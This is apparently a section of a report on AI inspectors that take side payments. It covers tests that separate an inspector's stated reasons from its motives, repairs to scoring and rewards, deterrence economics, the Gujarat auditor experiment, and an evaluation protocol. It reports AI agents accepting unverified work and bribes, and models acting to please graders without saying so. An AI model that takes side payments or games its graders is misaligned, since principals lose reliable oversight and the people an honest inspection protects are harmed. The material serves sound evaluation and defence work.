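Many models write out their reasoning before they decide, and an evaluator can also ask for an explanation afterwards. The evaluator can first use these reasons to check that the inspector noticed the change in incentive. In Cahyono's experiment, a DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." The agent had read the notice, so ignorance doesn't explain its acceptance. It also seems to have believed that accepting followed the rules, which supports the idea of a convention. But Cahyono offers such excerpts as illustrations and didn't measure how common they were.

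Giving an inspector a reason to lie can also show whether it hides what it did. Cahyono had an auditor ask GPT-6-Luna agents whether they had received the complete log, and the partner would lose 10 points if they said no. The agents had accepted unverified work in 50 of 60 verdicts, yet none of them lied to protect the partner. A person who had knowingly broken a rule would have had reason to lie, so the honest answers are some evidence that the agents saw nothing to hide. The answers could also come from a model that is careless about rules but honest when asked a direct question.

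A model's stated reasons are weak evidence of its motive because it can act on a consideration without mentioning it. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues tested mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, then, the model acted to please the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues also cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training, which found signs of awareness of the grader in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

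A sincere reason can also be wrong. The advisers who learned of their commission early may have believed in the option they recommended. If a payment lowers an inspector's estimate of contraband, the inspector may likewise report that estimate in good faith without mentioning the payment.

Answers to questions about corruption can also be a poor guide to what people do. In Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis's *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (2026), 396 people played a bribery game in groups of three citizens and a judge. Citizens could offer the judge up to 5 points per round, and the judge accepted or rejected each offer and could punish citizens at a cost. After the game, everyone rated how widespread corruption was in the country. The citizens' ratings had no systematic relationship to the bribes they had offered, but judges who had accepted more bribes and punished more tended to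 report more corruption. The question was about the country, not the players' own motives, so the result applies only loosely to an inspector's reasons. It does show that how much an answer reveals about someone's behavior can depend on their role.

An evaluator can test a stated reason by treating it as a prediction. Suppose an inspector says it passed a cargo because the shipping papers were in order. The evaluator can give fresh copies of the inspector the same case with faulty papers and the payment unchanged, and then with good papers and no payment. If the decision changes with the payment but not with the papers, the stated reason was false, whether or not the inspector believed it.

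### What each explanation predicts

The table at the end of this section applies to an inspector under orders to refuse payments. It has been accepting 5 points to pass a suspicious cargo, although a search could earn it 4 points at most. Each column changes one thing:

- **Payments stop counting:** the trader makes the same offer, but the inspector learns that it will get no points. The evaluator can announce this in the prompt or train the belief into a copy.
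- **Payment kept either way:** the inspector gets the points whether or not it searches.
- **Estimate first:** the inspector records the chance of contraband before it learns of the offer.
- **Memory wiped:** the inspector sees the same case and offer without any record of earlier cases.
- **Contraband proven:** the inspector receives complete evidence that the cargo is illegal.
- **Ban repeated:** the principal states again that the inspector must refuse payments, even if that costs it points.

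The table has two rows for corruption because a corrupt inspector may know what it is selling, or it may first convince itself that the cargo is probably clean. An inspector may believe payments are allowed because it misread its instructions or because they told it to maximize its own score. Such an inspector behaves like a corrupt one until the principal repeats the ban.

Pity, obedience, tampering and a habit from training share a row because none of the six changes affects them directly. Other tests can tell them apart. Deleting any order from the trader's message should stop an obedient inspector from taking the payment, and removing a sad story should stop one that acts out of pity. A copy of the model saved before the relevant training wouldn't have the habit, and a comparison with the original code could reveal tampering.

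An inspector with mixed motives will change its decision in only some runs, as GPT-6-Luna may have done when its rate of mutual acceptance fell to 56%. But with 100 runs per condition and acceptance rates near 50%, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points is hard to tell from chance.

| Explanation | Payments stop counting | Payment kept either way | Estimate first | Memory wiped | Contraband proven | Ban repeated |
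|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption, with an accurate estimate | Searches | Searches | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Corruption, with a self-serving estimate | Searches | Searches | Searches more | Passes | Searches more | Passes |
| Incoherence | No steady change | No steady change | No steady change | No steady change | No steady change | No steady change |
| Belief that the cargo is clean | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Searches | Passes |
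| Belief that payments are allowed | Searches | Searches | Passes | Passes | Passes | Searches |
| Gratitude for the payment | Searches more | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Convention learned in earlier cases | Passes | Passes | Passes | Searches | Searches | Passes |
| Pity, obedience, habit from training or tampering | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

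## Designing AI auditors that resist side payments

A developer has to know why an AI inspector accepts payments before trying to repair it, because each diagnosis calls for a different remedy.

| Diagnosis | What should help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| It misvalues offers or searches | Software that computes the value of a search, and an estimate recorded before the offer | A larger penalty, which it may also misvalue |
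| It seeks the payment | Payments that add nothing to its score, and a higher chance of detection | Better arithmetic |
| It has learned a habit | A memory reset or retraining, and an end to the rewards that taught the habit | An end to the payments alone |

### Repairs for each diagnosis

If an AI inspector is bad at valuing searches, it can estimate just p, the chance that a cargo holds contraband, and ordinary software can use p to calculate what a search is worth.

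The inspector should record p before it sees any offer, because a payment can bias the estimate, as commissions did for human advisers. But an offer is also evidence, so the software has to add it afterwards. In the Sheriff example, contraband is 85% likely after an offer and 29% likely without one. If half of all traders make offers, a smuggler is about 4.3 times as likely to make one as an honest trader. Suppose the inspector reads the shipping papers and puts the chance at 40%, which is odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying the odds by 4.3 raises the chance to 74%. With a fine of 4 points and compensation of 3, the value of a search goes from −0.2 points to about 2.2. (This assumes that the papers and the offer are independent pieces of evidence.)

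The decision can then follow a fixed rule, such as searching whenever the value is above zero and refusing every payment. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that organizations tend to adopt impersonal rules because supervisors can collude with the people they supervise. An inspector with no discretion has less to sell, but it can still accept payment for a false estimate. With these payoffs, a search is worthwhile when p is above 3/7, or about 43%, so an inspector can let the cargo through by reporting 42% instead of 44%.

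Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, studied how to pay people for accurate probabilities when someone may bribe them to misreport. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their condition for preventing bribes in one example is

β / v ≥ ℓ² / n

where β is the budget for paying the reporters, v is what the briber gains from each unit of change in the decision, ℓ is how steeply the decision responds to the reports, and n is the number of reporters. Halving the steepness cuts the necessary budget to a quarter, and doubling the number of reporters halves it. A rule that raises the chance of a search gradually with p should therefore be harder to corrupt than a sharp cutoff at 43%.

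A gradual rule sometimes passes cargoes that should be searched. To reward accuracy, the principal would have to open some of the cargoes that the inspector passed and check what they contained. Ten copies of one model may not count as ten independent reporters, because one message could sway them all.

If the inspector is motivated by the payment, the developer should make sure that side payments don't count toward its score, both in training and in use. At a real checkpoint, the software could block the transfer, report the offer to the principal, and remove the offer from the text that the deciding model reads. The offer would still count as evidence, but only in the software's calculation.

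A habit that depends on past cases should disappear when the developer clears the inspector's memory, as mutual acceptance did among the agents that checked each other's programs. Clearing the memory would also erase useful facts about traders, so the principal should keep those in a separate database. A habit from training survives a memory reset, so the developer has to retrain the model or return to an earlier version. Either kind of habit may come back if the rewards that taught it are still in place.

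### The danger of teaching an inspector to price offers

The main objection to improving an inspector's valuations is that the inspector may get better at profiting from bribes. Suppose an inspector maximizes only its own points and estimates a 95% chance of contraband after any offer. It values a search at 3.65 points, so it refuses the largest bribe the Sheriff rules allow, 3 points. If training corrects the estimate to 85%, the value of a search falls to 2.95 points and the inspector accepts that bribe, so the principal loses the protection the error had provided.

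A more accurate estimate can also raise the inspector's price. The inspector that failed to treat the offer as evidence sold passage for 1 point. With a correct estimate, it would demand 3, which fewer smugglers could afford, but it would still accept side payments.

Leaving the inspector ignorant is a bad defense against side payments, because an inspector with poor estimates also searches honest traders and misses smugglers who offer nothing. It wouldn't protect the principal for long either, since flagship models already avoided clear losses when they negotiated contracts, without special training in bribery.

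It is better to deal with the payoff first and to keep the calculation in software that cannot accept payments. The developer can also measure how often the inspector accepts offers of different sizes before and after training, including offers well above the reservation bribe. If the inspector begins to accept at exactly the price that the correct estimate implies, it has learned to set a price for leniency. If it refuses large offers as often as before, the better estimates have probably done no harm.

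### When a bribe still pays

A principal can also make bribes unprofitable by catching and punishing some of the inspectors that take them. Let d be the chance of detection, P the penalty and L the future income that the inspector loses if the principal catches it. An inspector that refuses a bribe of b keeps L. One that accepts gets b, keeps L with probability 1 − d, and pays P with probability d. Accepting pays if

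b + (1 − d)L − dP > L

which simplifies to

b > d(P + L)

With a detection chance of 0.1 and a total loss of 30, the threshold is 3, so the auditor still gains on average from any bribe above 3. To deter a bribe of 6, the principal has to double either the chance or the loss. Confiscating detected bribes without changing either would raise the threshold only to 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3.

The formula leaves out what the inspector could have earned from a search. In the Sheriff example that is 2.95 points, which raises the smallest bribe worth taking from 3 to 5.95. A smuggler with two illegal items would pay up to 6, so without the cap on bribes the two could still agree on a price between 5.95 and 6. Raising the detection chance from 0.10 to 0.11 lifts the inspector's minimum to 6.25, which is more than this smuggler would pay. However, a smuggler with more valuable goods could pay more, and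 the principal may not know how valuable the goods are.

In *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) use the same condition to model officials who judge other people's reputations and are paid from taxes. An official caught taking a bribe loses the salary, so the smallest acceptable bribe is the detection chance times the salary. Poorly funded institutions are therefore cheap to bribe. With one official who misjudges 2% of cases, cooperation can survive bribery only if the population size times the detection chance exceeds a threshold. This threshold is about 1.2 when taxes are 10% of the most people would rationally pay, and about 3 when they are 1%.

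### Wages, bonds and rewards

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), a standard starting point for this subject, proposes two ways to deter corruption among enforcers. The government can monitor enforcers and pay them enough that they don't want to risk their jobs, or it can give them a share of the victims' compensation.

The first remedy needs a wage above what the official could earn elsewhere. In the official's last period, there is no later income to lose, so that period's wage has to deter the bribe by itself. If the bribe is 3 and the detection chance is 0.1, the wage has to exceed the outside wage by 3 / 0.1 = 30. In the period before, the prospect of losing that 30 is already enough. This is expensive for the government, but Becker and Stigler noted that it can recover the cost by charging an entrance fee. The official pays 30 on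 joining and gets it back through the final wage, so the fee works like a bond.

Tirole looked at the bargain between the inspector and the inspected party. In one of his examples, a production engineer samples a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. If the two cannot exchange hidden payments, an engineer on a fixed salary has no reason to lie. Once they can, the engineer hides the faults and the two share the worker's gain. In the extreme case where the principal sees only that the goods have arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless, and the principal does better not to hire one. The engineer can still be useful if the principal later observes something related to the quality of the goods and can tie the engineer's pay to it.

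A contract is safe if the inspector and the trader together gain nothing from a false report. Suppose the inspector is certain that a cargo holds two illegal items. If it reports them, it earns 4 points and the trader loses 6, counting both the fine and the lost goods. Any bribe between 4 and 6 therefore benefits both. If the principal raises the inspector's reward to 6, no bribe can benefit both. The principal provides the extra 2 points for each such report.

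*Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) found that paying enforcers to report violations reduces bribery but encourages them to frame innocent people. An AI inspector that earns points for every violation it reports might likewise learn to call doubtful cases violations. The principal should reward the inspector only for violations that someone else has confirmed.

Penalties can also backfire. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, modeled an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution, and found that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose an inspector loses 2 points by making a visit and has a 50% chance of uncovering a violation, for which the factory would pay a bribe of 5 points. The visit is worth 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5 points. A penalty that takes away an expected 2 points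 per bribe reduces that to −0.5, so the inspector stops visiting and the factory pollutes freely. Mookherjee and Png still call bribery an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and argue that society should eliminate it. In the example, a reward of 5 points for an honest report would keep the inspector working without bribes.

Even legitimate rewards for detecting violations can discourage close monitoring. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* argues that enforcers paid per detection may avoid monitoring intensively, because strong deterrence leaves them with fewer violations to find.

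### What a wage or a penalty can mean for an AI

A language model has no use for a salary and loses nothing from a fine, but the deterrence condition can still apply to its training. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say an AI agent has an incentive only when the training signal makes a behavior more likely, whether or not the model thinks about rewards.

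Suppose a developer adds each bribe an inspector takes to its training score, catches one bribe in ten and deducts 30 points for each one caught. A bribe of 4 points then earns the inspector 4 − 3 = 1 point on average, so training makes it more likely to accept. If the developer keeps the penalty but leaves bribes out of the score, accepting one earns −3 points on average, whatever its size. Leaving bribes out of the score therefore works better than raising the penalty, because the developer doesn't have to guess how much a trader might offer.

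A penalty in the prompt is only text, but it may influence a model that has learned to pursue points. The penalty may work better with an explanation of the violation, as it did for the agents that checked each other's programs.

A developer could also threaten to replace a corrupt inspector. This would deter only a model that had the goal of staying in operation, and giving a model that goal would be unwise because it would also be a motive to hide mistakes. Wages and fines do work as incentives for the company that supplies the inspector, which has good reason to test its product if it may lose a contract.

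Side payments are easier to detect with an AI inspector than with a human one because the principal can log every decision and give a fresh copy of the inspector the same case without the offer. If this raised the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.5, an inspector that loses 30 when caught would be deterred from taking bribes of up to 15 instead of 3. The comparison produces false alarms when the inspector's decisions vary at random, so a single mismatch should lead to a review, not a penalty.

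### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on changing an inspector's incentives comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

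The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a new system with four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

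Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% exceeded it in the independent readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors made up a number that would pass.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It also reduced average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because those plants had been so far above the limit that most of their readings still exceeded it.

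Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly where the new rules applied. They already knew how to measure pollution, so training them in measurement would not have addressed the cause. The experiment was in effect an incentive-change test on human inspectors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They expected the parts to depend on one another. For instance, auditors who were paid more but not rechecked could still take side payments. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests this pay had an effect of its own, though that comparison wasn't randomized.

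A principal could copy much of this for an AI inspector. The inspected party shouldn't choose the inspector or pay its vendor, and the vendor's fee shouldn't depend on what the inspector finds. Someone independent should recheck a random sample of decisions. Records of offers should go to the principal, since showing them to everyone encouraged some groups in the shared-pool games to pay more. The auditors' response to pay may not carry over, because it depended on firms that wanted the income.

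### Training an auditor alongside the agent it checks

Agarwal and colleagues applied the economics of law enforcement to a pair of language models. A solver answers a question, and an auditor, which has the inspector's role, decides whether to challenge the answer. The solver gains Ω from giving a persuasive wrong answer. It gets r_A if its answer stands and r_M if the auditor exposes it. The auditor earns r_catch for exposing a wrong answer, pays r_audit for each audit, and loses a further r_fp for a false alarm. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone when

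chance of a good answer = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

chance of an audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

Suppose Ω is 1 and the gap between r_A and r_M is 4. The auditor gains 5 for a catch and loses 1 for each audit and 1 for each false alarm. The solver then answers well 67% of the time, and the auditor checks 25% of answers. If the developer punishes wrong answers more, widening the gap to 10, the auditor checks only 10% of answers and the solver still answers well 67% of the time. As in Tsebelis's inspection model, the heavier penalty reduces checking without reducing violations. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 5 to 11 does increase the solver's share of good answers, to 83%.

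This balance is generally unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards during training. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The solver wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor wrote a test meant to expose a bug or abstained. A separate controller chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well each had served the principal's goals. The principal ranked a correct program highest and an undetected wrong one lowest.

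The share of tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. Under three comparison methods with fixed rewards, it ended between 59.8% and 62.2%. On 400 tasks from another benchmark, the share was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for a pair trained with a simple fixed reward.

Much of this came from abstaining. On the second benchmark, the solver completed fewer tasks than the solver with the fixed reward, and the system did worse by the principal's own measure. Each method had only one training run. Nobody offered the auditor a side payment, so the study can't show that adjustable rewards prevent bribery. It does give developers a reason to watch whether an auditor keeps checking once violations become rare. One remedy is to plant known violations among the real cases so the auditor always has something to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical contract by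 Rahman that works similarly.

### Institutions and models

An inspector's surroundings may matter as much as its rewards. Vedanta and Kumaraguru compared six models in three kinds of simulated government, none of which was meant to model a real country. The "communist" government concentrated power in the executive, the "socialist" one had an elected legislature and a planned mixed economy, and the "federal" one separated the branches of power. The table shows the share of runs with at least one clear case of core corruption, which includes bribery, theft and favoritism.

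| Model | Concentrated executive | Mixed economy with elected legislature | Separated branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government mattered more than the choice of model, except where a model's rate of corruption was already at the maximum. The clearest exception is Qwen3.5-4B, which behaved corruptly in every run under every structure.

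In the table, structure makes more difference than model when only GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are compared. Their average rates range from 15% to 51% across structures and from 23% to 49% across models. When the two smallest Qwen models are included, model makes more difference, with averages ranging from 40% to 61% across structures and from 23% to 80% across models. No structure was worst for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was highest under separated branches, and GPT-5-mini's was highest under a concentrated executive.

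Each figure also comes from only 8 to 12 runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with separated branches, the 95% confidence interval is 26% to 88%. A single bad segment makes the whole run count as corrupt, so longer transcripts have more chances to be counted that way. According to the paper, light safeguards, such as a charter that bans bribes, help in some settings, but its appendix lists the planned comparisons of safeguards as not yet run.

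Developers can't assume from these results that a good institution will control a bad model, or that a model that behaved well in one institution will behave well in another, so evaluators should test the model and the institution together.

### An evaluation protocol for a new AI auditor

Vedanta and Kumaraguru recommend stress tests before anyone gives an AI agent real authority, along with enforceable rules, logs and human oversight of important actions. For an AI inspector that may receive side payments, the tests could run in this order:

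1. Write the inspector's duty into its prompt, including what it must do with an offer, and fix the list of payoffs to consider. Only then can a later result justify calling an acceptance corrupt.

2. Give the inspector cases with known contents and no offers. If it often searches the wrong cargoes, it isn't ready for the job, whatever it does about bribes. If it does well, its pass rate becomes the baseline for the other tests.

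3. Ask for the probability of contraband before and after an offer that carries no information. If the estimate moves more than it does after an irrelevant fact, the developer should separate the estimate from the offer. If it holds steady and is accurate, the evaluator can use it to calculate reservation bribes.

4. Measure the acceptance curve in the inspector's real setting, with several wordings and with offers from zero to more than any trader is likely to pay. If the inspector accepts none of 300 offers, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about 1% of offers like these. That may not be low enough. A trader who could try 100 times against a 1% acceptance rate would succeed at least once with a probability of 63%.

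5. If the inspector accepts some offers, run the expected-value and revealed-preference tests. Contradictory choices or clear losses justify the repairs for misvaluation. Coherent choices do not clear the inspector, and they make the next step more important.

6. Change the incentive. An inspector that stops accepting when the payments no longer count, but keeps accepting them after the principal repeats the ban, is probably corrupt and shouldn't do the job until the developer has changed what it is scored on. If it stops only when it loses its memory, the developer should reset the memory and remove the rewards behind the habit. If none of these changes matters, the evaluator should look for obedience, pity, tampering or a habit from training.

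7. Make the repair and repeat the tests from step 2 with new cases. A lower acceptance rate for every size of offer, with no loss of accuracy, justifies a trial. If the inspector now refuses small bribes and accepts large ones, the repair has only raised its price.

8. Start the trial with limited authority. People should approve the important decisions, and independent checkers should reopen a random 20% of the cargoes that the inspector passed. If it passes 1,000 cargoes and the checkers find no contraband in 200 of them, the principal can be 95% confident that it missed contraband in fewer than about 1.5% of those it passed. This justifies more authority over similar cargoes, but the random checks should continue, because traders may later make offers that nobody tested.
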